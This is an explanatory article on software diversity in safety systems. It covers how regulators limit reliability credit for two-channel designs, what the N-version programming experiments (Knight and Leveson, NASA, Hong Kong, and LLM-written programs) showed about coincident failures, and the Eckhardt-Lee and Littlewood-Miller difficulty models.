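# How safety regulators limit credit for software diversity

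## What does it mean to give credit for software diversity?

Software diversity is the deliberate use of different programs for the same safety job, so that a mistake in one program does not defeat the others. Engineers have used it for decades in nuclear reactor protection systems and Airbus flight controls. A designer who installs two different programs usually wants something from the regulator in return, such as acceptance of a better reliability figure for the pair than for either program alone, or relaxation of some other requirement. Credit for diversity is whatever improvement or relaxation the regulator accepts. Nuclear and aviation regulators give some credit but limit it, as do assessors who work to IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software.

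### A reactor trip system with two computers

A nuclear reactor must be able to shut down quickly when something goes wrong, such as a coolant pump stopping. Its trip system does this by monitoring temperature, pressure and flow. If a reading crosses a set limit, the system releases the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Each time the plant needs this shutdown is called a demand. The system's probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that it fails to act when a demand occurs. A system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 would miss about one demand in a thousand over a very long run, provided the demands came in the mix that the real plant produces.

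Suppose the trip system has two computers. Each has its own sensors, processor, program and output to the rods, so each can trip the reactor by itself. A complete path of this kind is a channel. Having more than one channel for the same function is redundancy, whether the channels are alike or different, and if the designers put deliberately different programs in the two computers, they have added software diversity. Because either channel is enough, engineers call the arrangement a one-out-of-two system. It misses a demand only when both channels fail on that same demand, which is a joint failure. (Either channel can also shut down a healthy reactor by mistake. That costs money and puts stress on the plant, but the pfd leaves it out.)

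*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) describes the one-out-of-two trip system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. The primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, much of it for self-testing and managing its own hardware. The secondary system does far less and is hard-wired, so it needs no software.

The operator of such a plant has to convince the regulator with a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Part of the argument is that the design meets a target pfd for the trip function, which comes from an analysis of the whole plant. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts on demand, SIL 1 covers pfds between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to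 SIL 4, which covers 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The level also determines how rigorous the development methods have to be. Methods matter so much because nobody can measure the reliability of a computer-based system precisely, as eleven nuclear regulators and technical bodies agree in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026).

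### Why a second copy of the program adds little

Redundancy works well against hardware that wears out. A relay sticks because of dirt, heat or age, and an identical relay in the next cabinet will probably stick at some other time. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats simple hardware failures as mostly random because two of them rarely coincide unless they have a common cause, such as a flood that reaches both cabinets. The failure of several channels from a single cause is called a common-cause failure, and it limits what redundancy can achieve even for relays.

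Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the specification, design or code, not because it wears out. The failure recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and engineers call it a systematic failure. *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, a joint report by the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian aviation authorities (the ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team), describes how such a failure develops. The mistake is already present in the certified design but has no effect until some combination of inputs, internal state, operating conditions and crew actions triggers it. Typically, nobody foresaw that combination, so nobody tested it. The undesired behaviour may then stay within one component, or spread and stop the system from doing its job.

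It can seem odd to attach a probability to a program at all, since given the same inputs and the same stored values it will do the same thing every time. The chance lies in which demand the plant produces next. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the next demand is $x$, and let $f_A(x)$ be 1 if program A fails on $x$ and 0 if it succeeds. Then

$$\text{pfd}_A = \sum_x p(x)\, f_A(x),$$

which is the total probability of all the demands that A handles wrongly. For a one-out-of-two system with programs A and B, the probability of joint failure is

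$$\text{pfd}_{AB} = \sum_x p(x)\, f_A(x)\, f_B(x),$$

which counts only the demands that both programs handle wrongly. If B is a copy of A and receives the same inputs, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the same function, the product is 1 wherever A fails, and the joint pfd equals the pfd of A. As far as software faults go, the second computer has bought nothing.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) collects cases in which redundant computers running the same software failed together. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software. The active unit shut itself down on a numeric overflow, as designed, but the backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. A British air traffic control server failed over to a standby that ran the same software and also shut down, which disrupted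 up to 1,900 flights. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other report of the problem. Such a long service record is some evidence that the triggering conditions are rare, but it is little evidence of whether several identical computers will survive them.

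In practice, copies of the same program do not always receive exactly the same inputs, because designers can feed each one from sensors in different places. A fault triggered only by a very narrow range of inputs may then affect one copy and not the other. But the sensors all measure the same physical situation, as Ashmore and his co-authors point out, and two healthy sensors will seldom give very different readings. ONR therefore accepts that simple redundancy may improve software reliability to a limited extent, but says the improvement is hard to prove.

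### Two meanings of independence

The obvious remedy is to make $f_A$ and $f_B$ different functions, and designers try to do this by using separate teams. The nuclear regulators' common position lists fifteen kinds of good practice for diverse systems. They include independent teams for requirements, development and verification, with no direct communication between the development teams, and different programming languages, compilers, operating systems and hardware. These are all forms of development independence, which is the separation of the people, tools and methods that produce the two channels. Development independence describes how a project is organised, so an auditor can check it from records and interviews.

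Failure independence is a statistical property of the finished channels. It holds when the probability of joint failure equals the product of the two separate probabilities:

$$\text{pfd}_{AB} = \text{pfd}_A \times \text{pfd}_B.$$

Independence means that knowing A has failed on a demand does not change the probability that B will fail on it. An auditor cannot establish this from an organisation chart. In the calculations above, the joint pfd is the total probability of the demands on which both programs fail, and it can be anything from zero to the smaller of the two pfds. Independence corresponds to one value in that range, and nothing about the way two teams work makes the joint pfd take that value.

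Littlewood and Rushby argue that programs that teams develop independently cannot be expected to fail independently, because some demands are harder than others. For example, the sudden stop of a pump may be easy for any competent programmer to handle, while a slow loss of pressure with one sensor stuck may be hard for everybody. So if channel A fails on some demand, you have reason to think the demand is a hard one, and your estimate of the chance that channel B fails on it should go up.

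Separate teams can also make the same mistakes because they usually work from the same specification. If it leaves out a dangerous condition, both programs will too. Partly for this reason, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software recommends functional diversity, in which the teams work on different problems. For example, one channel might trip the reactor on temperature and the other on pressure. Even then, an operating system common to both channels can make them fail together. The task force considers total independence extremely hard, and usually impossible, to demonstrate, and says safety cases should tolerate some dependence of unknown size.

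Dependence can in principle also make two programs fail together less often than independence predicts, perhaps never, if their weak spots lie in quite different places. Independence is therefore not the best outcome a designer can hope for. It gets so much attention because it would let an assessor calculate the joint pfd from the two individual pfds, which are much easier to support with evidence.

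### What full credit would be worth

Sizewell B needed a protection function with a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10 million. ONR describes the usual way to reach that figure, which is to combine a primary system at 1 in 1,000 with a secondary system at 1 in 10,000 and multiply the two probabilities. This gives full credit for diversity, and it is correct only if the two systems fail independently.

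Multiplying the two systems' pfds is attractive because two short test campaigns appear to replace a much longer one. To support a pfd of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, ONR expects about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure. Testing the pair directly to support a pfd of 1 in 10 million at the same confidence would take roughly 46 million.

Giving credit for diversity means assuming a value for a third number, the chance that the primary system also fails on a demand where the secondary has failed. The joint pfd is the secondary's pfd times that chance. The table shows how the joint pfd changes with that chance while the separate pfds stay at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

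| Chance that the primary also fails when the secondary fails | Joint pfd | Compared with the multiplied figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent failures) | 1 in 10 million | the same |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 10 times worse |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times worse |
| certain | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times worse |

In the second row, the primary system still protects the plant in 99 of every 100 cases where the secondary fails, yet multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities gives a chance of both failing that is ten times too low. Tests could hardly reveal this error, because an assessor would want to see several hundred failures of the secondary system to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000. At one failure in 10,000 demands, that would take millions of demands.

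In the third row, the pair is a hundred times worse than the multiplied figure but still ten times better than its better channel alone, so a regulator who gave no credit would undervalue the design. Littlewood and Rushby think pessimists have been unfair to diversity for this reason. They see ample evidence that diversity improves reliability on average, but very little evidence of how large the average improvement is. Estimating the improvement for a particular pair of programs remains very difficult.

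Sizewell B overcame the difficulty because its secondary system was simple hardware. ONR says the justification relied on that simplicity, and it considers whether failure probabilities can be multiplied for two complex computer systems an open question despite considerable research. A designer also cannot easily take the credit by relaxing the requirements on each program, because the task force's common position does not accept diversity as a substitute for evidence that each channel meets its own specification.

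Regulators limit the credit in four ways. British nuclear inspectors normally accept no claimed probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000 for any single computer-based safety system, and where a plant needs better they expect a simple hardware system beside it. Under IEC 61508, a designer who combines two sufficiently independent channels may claim an increase of at most one level in systematic capability, the standard's rating of confidence that systematic failures are under control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds in its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a shared software defect is, so it has applicants assume that redundant channels fail together and show that the plant can withstand this. Aircraft certifiers judge each case individually because their methods for assessing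 common errors are qualitative and, as the ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team acknowledges, the authorities have struggled to agree on a consistent measure of how much protection is enough.

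## Do independently written programs fail on the same inputs?

Until the mid-1980s nobody had properly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In two early experiments the researchers accepted an output as correct whenever the versions agreed, so they could have missed a mistake all the versions shared. John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, then ran an experiment mainly to test independence. They published it in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

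### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The experiment was on N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. The decision depends on fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius.

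Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions about the specification by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to every student. The students could use any textbook they liked, since two companies working separately might well use the same one. Each finished version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each version, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

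They then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests in an earlier project. Each run produced 241 values, only one of which was the launch decision. A version failed a case if any of the 241 values was wrong or if the program crashed. Even under this strict definition, six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 handled more than 99.9% of the cases correctly. The worst version failed on 9,656 cases, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000.

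Some coincidences would occur even if the versions failed independently, so the question is how many to expect. If version $i$ fails on a random case with probability $p_i$, and the failures are independent, the probability that no version fails is

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1 - p_i),$$

the probability that exactly one fails is

$$P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j),$$

and the probability that two or more fail is $1 - P_0 - P_1$. With the measured failure rates this comes to about 127 cases in the million, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On 551 of these cases exactly two versions failed, on 343 three did, and on two cases eight of the 27 versions failed together. Their test statistic, which measures the gap between observation and expectation in standard deviations, was 100.51. Anything above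 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

### Mistakes that several students made

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more versions. In one shared fault, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong at the program's limited precision. Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed, but the first version also failed all 37 times that the second did.

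Knight and Leveson blamed the shared faults on gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, and thought the specification was not at fault. They suspected that some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been most difficult. They also suggested that compilers and testing may catch the careless slips that only one programmer makes but miss the subtle errors that many make. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so coming from the same university does not explain the coincidences.

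The later paper *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that apparently different mistakes could also produce correlated failures. Some inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution, so two programmers can make mistakes in different places and their programs can still fail on the same input. This made shared faults look harder to design away. The next section covers the probability models that explain these correlated failures.

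In other experiments the specification did cause shared faults. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) reports that Peter Bishop surveyed nine diversity experiments and concluded that the specification and people's interpretation of it were the major cause of similar faults.

### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to invent N-version programming, and from his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written nearly five years after the first results appeared. The critics mainly objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, not N-version programming as UCLA practised it. The experiment had imposed no development standard, its acceptance test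 was short, and the problem was small, with a six-page specification that one student met in 327 lines. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. The critics also cited a UCLA study in which teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. The 200 cases were only an entry check for the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long partly because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. Counting identical faults could not show whether programs failed independently, because different faults can make two programs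 fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published the failure data needed to test independence.

Knight and Leveson were clearly right about the statistics. Their data rejected independence by an enormous margin, and the critics had no comparable data. The critics' conjecture about rigorous development was harder to dismiss. Testing it would have required a controlled experiment in which teams built the same program by different methods, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that nobody had run one.

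### How much a second version still helped

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the independence assumption did not hold for this particular problem, and that a multi-version system might be less reliable than the theory predicted. Some readers took the experiment as proof that diversity does not work, but a second version did reduce failures. An average version failed on about 702 cases in a million, while both versions in an average pair failed on about 13. A one-out-of-two system would therefore have been about 54 times better than a single program, compared with about 1,900 times better if failures had been independent.

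Pairs vary widely around the average. The table shows four pairs from Knight and Leveson's results, each with one version from Virginia and one from Irvine. The expected column gives the number of joint failures to expect if the two versions failed independently.

| Versions | Failures of the first | Failures of the second | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
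| 8 and 20 | 323 | 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 25 | 2,297 | 97 | 0.2 | 94 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 | 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 | 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Version 20 failed on every input that version 8 failed on, so running the two side by side would have been no better than running version 8 alone. Versions 3 and 24 never failed on the same input. All the students had worked under the same rules of separation. From the individual failure rates alone, an assessor would have expected less than one joint failure from either pair.

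### NASA's twenty versions and a repeat in Hong Kong

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Teams at four American universities wrote twenty versions of a program that estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. The versions then went through about 920,000 operational tests. Seven passed them all, but as many as eight of the others failed on the same test. Knight and Leveson give the average failure rate as 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three versions with majority voting, a thirtyfold improvement. They say that the NASA data were also inconsistent with the versions failing independently.

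*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 61 distinct faults that system testing exposed in twenty versions. Fewer than 12% were correlated to any degree, although some similar faults appeared in as many as 14 versions. Most of these similar faults were trivial, and ambiguities in the specification caused the only two difficult ones.

In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote the same program the NASA teams had written 17 years earlier, but in C instead of Pascal and from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, compared the two projects and found some of the same mistakes in both. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to cut the sensor inputs down to 12 bits. Thirteen Hong Kong teams made the same error in the display module, although it was one of the easiest parts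 of the program. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers in both projects neglected the module because it looked easy.

Testing caught those faults before the final trial, in which only four of the 34 versions failed at all in 100,000 random cases. Cai and colleagues counted 57 coincident failures, and the failure rates they print imply that independence would have produced about 63. The total is therefore close to independence, but the individual pairs are not. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times where independence predicts 8, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together where it predicts 17. On average a pair was well over a thousand times better than a single version. (Cai and colleagues claim an improvement of 900 to 20,000 times for three versions, but they reach it by counting each coincidence in only one group of three, when every pair of versions belongs to 32 such groups.)

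This is the best support for the critics' view that a more disciplined process reduces coincident failures, but it is weak. All the failures came from four versions, and the two projects differed in specification, language, training and team size. The Hong Kong teams also faced a common acceptance test of about 1,200 cases, which Knight and Leveson had avoided, so some of the reduction may be due to the testing. A real project has no reason to avoid a common test, since it can remove a shared fault from every version.

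### Thousands of programs from a competition website

Even 34 versions are too few to show how the benefit of diversity varies with the quality of the programs. To get a larger sample, Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, used programs from a website where anyone can submit solutions to programming exercises. They analysed 36,123 programs for one exercise and then 89,402 programs for sixty exercises.

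If two programs have the same probability of failure on demand (pfd) and fail independently, the pair's pfd is lower than a single program's by a factor of 1/pfd. That is a factor of 10 for programs that fail on one demand in 10, and 10,000 for programs that fail on one in 10,000. Van der Meulen found that pairs of unreliable programs came close to this improvement. Pairs of reliable programs fell short of it, with an average improvement of about a hundredfold. This is a problem for safety systems, because each channel is supposed to be very reliable already, and assuming independence predicts the largest improvement for reliable channels.

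Van der Meulen and Revilla also paired programs written in different languages. This helped only a little, even though programmers tend to make different mistakes in different languages. For example, Ashmore and colleagues note from the same line of research that programmers were more likely to get a certain kind of loop wrong in C than in Pascal.

The large number of programs makes these averages more trustworthy than those from a single class of students. But for most exercises van der Meulen tried each program on only 2,500 or 10,000 demands, so a program that fails more rarely than that could show no failures. He also knew little about the programmers, who worked without any controls and often kept resubmitting until the website accepted a program. Programs written by AI coding agents also fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus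 (2026) counted 429 coincident failures among 48 such programs written to Knight and Leveson's specification, against about 115 expected.

### Student programs and industrial safety software

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programs written by students and hobbyists. Ashmore and colleagues object that none of these programs went through the rigorous development that aircraft software does. Strict coding rules might leave professionals fewer ways to solve a problem, and a common education might lead them to the same solution. International teams might differ more. Nobody knows how these effects balance. Knight and Leveson's programs were also small. The longest had 1,004 lines, about a hundredth of the length of the primary protection software at Sizewell B. Many faults in large systems arise where components meet, and a small program has few such places.

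Knight and Leveson had some good answers to criticisms of their experiment. A real project would probably duplicate only its most critical functions, which may be small. The average version would have met SIL 3 on the test cases they used, so the programs were not bad. One programmer had more than ten years of professional experience, yet his program failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student who had none. They thought students' errors might even be more random than professionals', in which case the experiment would understate how often independently written programs fail together.

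Programs that students wrote separately in Virginia and Irvine did not fail independently, which is good enough evidence against a general rule that separate development by itself produces independent failures. But to use the 54-fold or hundredfold improvement in a nuclear safety case, an assessor needs a reason to think that the plant's two programs resemble the students' programs in the ways that affect joint failure, and no experiment so far has provided one.

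Fewer studies cover professional software, and they measure other things. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 1985 trial on a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines, which professional programmers wrote to normal commercial standards. The system checked the output of each important block of code and ran an alternative version if the output was unacceptable. This handled 165 of 222 potential failures adequately. Van der Meulen describes a comparison of nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which disagreed in the first or second decimal place on identical input. Software errors caused the disagreements, which were not random.

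The most encouraging results come from database servers. Ilir Gashi, Peter Popov and Lorenzo Strigini collected bug reports for four widely used products, including Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server, and checked whether bugs reported in one product also made the others fail. According to van der Meulen, very few bugs affected more than one product and none caused failures in more than two. Many of the bugs made a server misbehave without crashing, which standard fault-tolerance schemes for databases do not cover. But bug reports do not record how often users meet the conditions that trigger a bug, so these counts are not enough to calculate the probability of joint failure.

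## Why do failures coincide when the developers work apart?

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of their problem were hard for every student. Eckhardt and Lee had already built a probability model around the same idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They showed that programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams that write them never influence each other.

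### The difficulty of a demand

In the earlier formulas for joint failure, the two programs are fixed and only the next demand is uncertain. Eckhardt and Lee treat the programs as uncertain too, because nobody knows in advance what a team will deliver. They model development as drawing one program at random from the population of programs that teams could write for a specification.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program drawn at random fails on demand $x$. Suppose a thousand teams each wrote a reactor trip program, and a hundred of the programs failed on a slow loss of pressure with one sensor stuck. Then $\theta$ for that demand would be about 0.1. Eckhardt and Lee called $\theta$ the intensity of coincident errors, but later writers call it the difficulty function. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that it depends on the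 development process as well as on the demand. If teams had different training or tools, a different proportion of their programs might fail.

Averaging the difficulty over all demands, each weighted by its probability $p(x)$, gives the average pfd of a single program:

$$E[\theta] = \sum_x p(x)\,\theta(x).$$

Now let two teams work completely apart. In the model this means two separate draws from the population, neither of which affects the other. On any particular demand $x$, each program fails with probability $\theta(x)$ and the two failures are independent, so both programs fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Over all demands, the average probability of joint failure is

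$$E[\text{pfd}_{AB}] = \sum_x p(x)\,\theta(x)^2 = E[\theta^2].$$

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Applying this to $\theta$ gives

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The term $(E[\theta])^2$ is what an assessor gets by multiplying the average pfds of the two programs. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between demands. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the demands that can occur are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications. If difficulty varies at all, joint failure is on average more likely than it would be if the programs failed independently.

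Tossing two coins can illustrate why separately developed programs fail together. Under one condition, each coin comes up tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. Somebody picks one of the two conditions at random, with equal probability, and tosses both coins. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would come up tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 0.16 and 0.36. Neither coin affects the other, but both are tossed under the same condition, just as two programs respond to the same demand.

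Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that developers work completely independently, which is more than an auditor could expect to find in practice, yet it does not follow that their programs fail independently. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a very similar model that Hughes published for hardware in 1987. If one of two cooling pumps does not start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other pump is also more likely to fail.

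### Why the second channel may add so little

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.1 on 1% of demands and 0 on all the others. An average program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands, or 1 in 1,000. If the two channels failed independently, they would fail together on 1 demand in a million. The model gives 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The second channel therefore improves reliability tenfold, rather than the thousandfold that independence would give.

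When channel A fails, the demand must be one of the hard 1%, and on those demands channel B fails one time in ten. In general, the chance that B fails when A has failed is

$$\frac{E[\theta^2]}{E[\theta]} = E[\theta] + \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]},$$

which here is 0.001 + 0.099 = 0.1.

The size of the improvement depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In every row of this table, an average program fails on 1 demand in 1,000.

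| Share of demands that are hard | Difficulty of each hard demand | Average joint pfd | Improvement from the second channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | none |

In these examples, the improvement from a second channel is one divided by the difficulty of a hard demand, regardless of the share of demands that are hard. Suppose better development cuts that share from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the remaining hard demands just as difficult. Each program becomes ten times more reliable, but a second channel still improves reliability only tenfold, whereas independence would predict a factor of 10,000. This may be why van der Meulen and Revilla found an average improvement of only about a hundredfold for pairs of reliable programs. If better development made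 the hard demands easier instead, the benefit of a second channel would grow.

The same uncertainty affects the beta factor, the fraction of one channel's failures that engineers assume will also affect the other channel. Engineers who use a fixed beta factor assume that this fraction stays the same as the channels improve. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether it does. He suggests that, in the worst case, a lot of effort on each channel might do little to reduce the failures they share.

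Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they assumed distributions that seemed reasonable to them. In one, no program failed on any of nearly 99% of inputs, a tenth of all programs failed on the hardest inputs, and an average program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. These figures imply that a one-out-of-two system would be about 34 times better than a single program, compared with about 4,900 times better if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee themselves studied majority voting, and calculated that getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen versions, rather than the five needed under independence. They also found that extra versions can make voting worse. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, a larger vote on that input is more likely to go wrong. A one-out-of-two system avoids this problem because it needs only one correct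 channel.

### Forcing the channels to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's two teams draw from the same population of programs, so their programs differ only by chance. A project can also make the teams work differently, for example by requiring different programming languages, algorithms or testing methods. This is called forced diversity, and Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover it. Each development method has its own population of programs and therefore its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$. On any one demand the two programs still fail independently, and averaging over demands gives

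$$E[\text{pfd}_{AB}] = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard under method A tend to be hard under method B too. It is negative if those demands tend to be easy under method B, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. When the methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance is the variance of that function, and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's.

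To continue the example, suppose method A has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of demands, and method B has a difficulty of 0.1 on a different 1%. Each program still fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but the two never fail together because no demand is hard for both. The covariance is minus one in a million, which exactly cancels the product of the two pfds. Real methods are unlikely to divide the demands this neatly. The next table shows how the joint pfd changes if some of the hard demands overlap.

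| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Average joint pfd | Improvement from the second channel |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times |
| 0% | 0 | no joint failures |

The third row matches independence, because chance alone would produce an overlap of 1%. So even to justify multiplying the two pfds, an assessor would need to know that at most 1 in 100 of the demands that are hard under one method are also hard under the other. This is difficult to know, because nobody has been able to list those demands.

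Forced diversity can be a good choice without such knowledge. The square of $\theta_A - \theta_B$ is never negative, so the average joint pfd of a mixed pair cannot exceed the midpoint between the figures for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs. If those two figures are equal, mixing the methods does no harm on average, and any difference between the difficulty functions helps. Littlewood and colleagues therefore regard Eckhardt and Lee's model as the most pessimistic case. But they warn that using a poor method can outweigh the benefit of mixing. Suppose method B had a difficulty of 0.5 on A's hard demands. A mixed pair would then fail together on at least 5 demands in 10,000, five times as often as two A programs, even if the demands hardest for B were different ones.

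There is little evidence that negative covariance occurs in practice. According to a review by Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative correlation in data from another experiment, whose programs contained deliberately planted errors, but the review describes that case as rather contrived.

A more recent paper, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), paired programs that people had submitted to a programming-exercise website before AI coding tools were common with programs that large language models had written for the same exercises. The difficulty functions of the two groups were very different. In one exercise, 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases each caused more than 20% of the human programs to fail, while none caused more than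 5% of the programs from commercial AI models to fail. In another exercise, most test cases were harder for the AI programs.

In the exercise with 5,000 test cases that commercial models found easy, some groups of mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. Almeida and colleagues call this a rare instance of negative correlation. They also warn that a single type of fault can dominate the most reliable groups of programs and inflate the apparent gain. One combination improved reliability by a factor of 2.9 million, compared with 100,000 under independence, and they describe such results as anomalies. In a third exercise, mixed pairs of equally reliable programs improved reliability by a factor of only about 400. Pairs in dissimilar languages usually did better than pairs in the same language, but pairing C with C++ often gained almost nothing,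 as expected for such similar languages.

### Mistakes in the specification

Forced diversity does not help if the shared specification leaves out a dangerous condition. Both $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are then close to 1 on the demands where that condition occurs, whatever language or algorithm the teams use.

Suppose the two methods in the example have no hard demands in common, but the specification omits a condition that accounts for 1 demand in 100,000. The joint pfd rises from zero to 1 in 100,000, about ten times what independence predicts. Each program's pfd rises only from 0.00100 to 0.00101, so an assessor who looked at the channels separately would be unlikely to notice the change.

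Ambiguous wording can have a similar effect. Ron and colleagues had coding agents write Knight and Leveson's program, and traced many of the coincident failures to particularly hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The same few families of bugs appeared in programs from different agents and in different languages. In one exercise that Almeida and colleagues studied, more than 20% of the commercial models' programs failed on 98 of the 99 test cases, although people had found most of those cases only moderately difficult. The researchers attribute this to requirements such as the exact output format, which the models could miss even when their algorithm was right.

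The specification can also link the teams while they work. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, one team finds a fault in the specification and the managers send a correction to both teams. If the correction is right, both programs improve, but if it is wrong, both teams may build in the same new fault. The two draws in the model are then no longer independent.

Functional diversity, such as having one channel trip the reactor on temperature and the other on pressure, avoids some of these shared mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues treat it as a special kind of forced diversity that needs its own evidence. Engineers recommend it partly because different sensors and actuators are less likely to break down together, but design faults in the two programs may not cause failures independently. The programmers of the two trips may still find the same plant conditions difficult.

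### The average pair and the pair in the plant

Both models give averages over all the programs teams might have written. A regulator has to judge the two programs the teams actually wrote, which may be much better or worse than average.

Two different populations of programs could give the example's difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of demands. In one, every program fails on its own random tenth of the hard demands. If there are many hard demands, almost every pair has a joint pfd close to 1 in 10,000. In the other, nine programs out of ten are perfect, and the tenth fails on every hard demand. In that population, 99 pairs in 100 never fail together, but the remaining pair fails together on 1 demand in 100, which is 100 times the average. Both populations have the same difficulty function, so even an assessor who knew it exactly could not tell which kind of pair the plant had.

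For this reason Littlewood and colleagues want to know the whole distribution of joint pfds, not just the mean. Diversity might look better when judged on the whole distribution. In their hypothetical example, a second channel only halves the average pfd but makes the pfd that an assessor can claim with 99% confidence ten times lower. The second program would mainly protect against an unusually bad first one.

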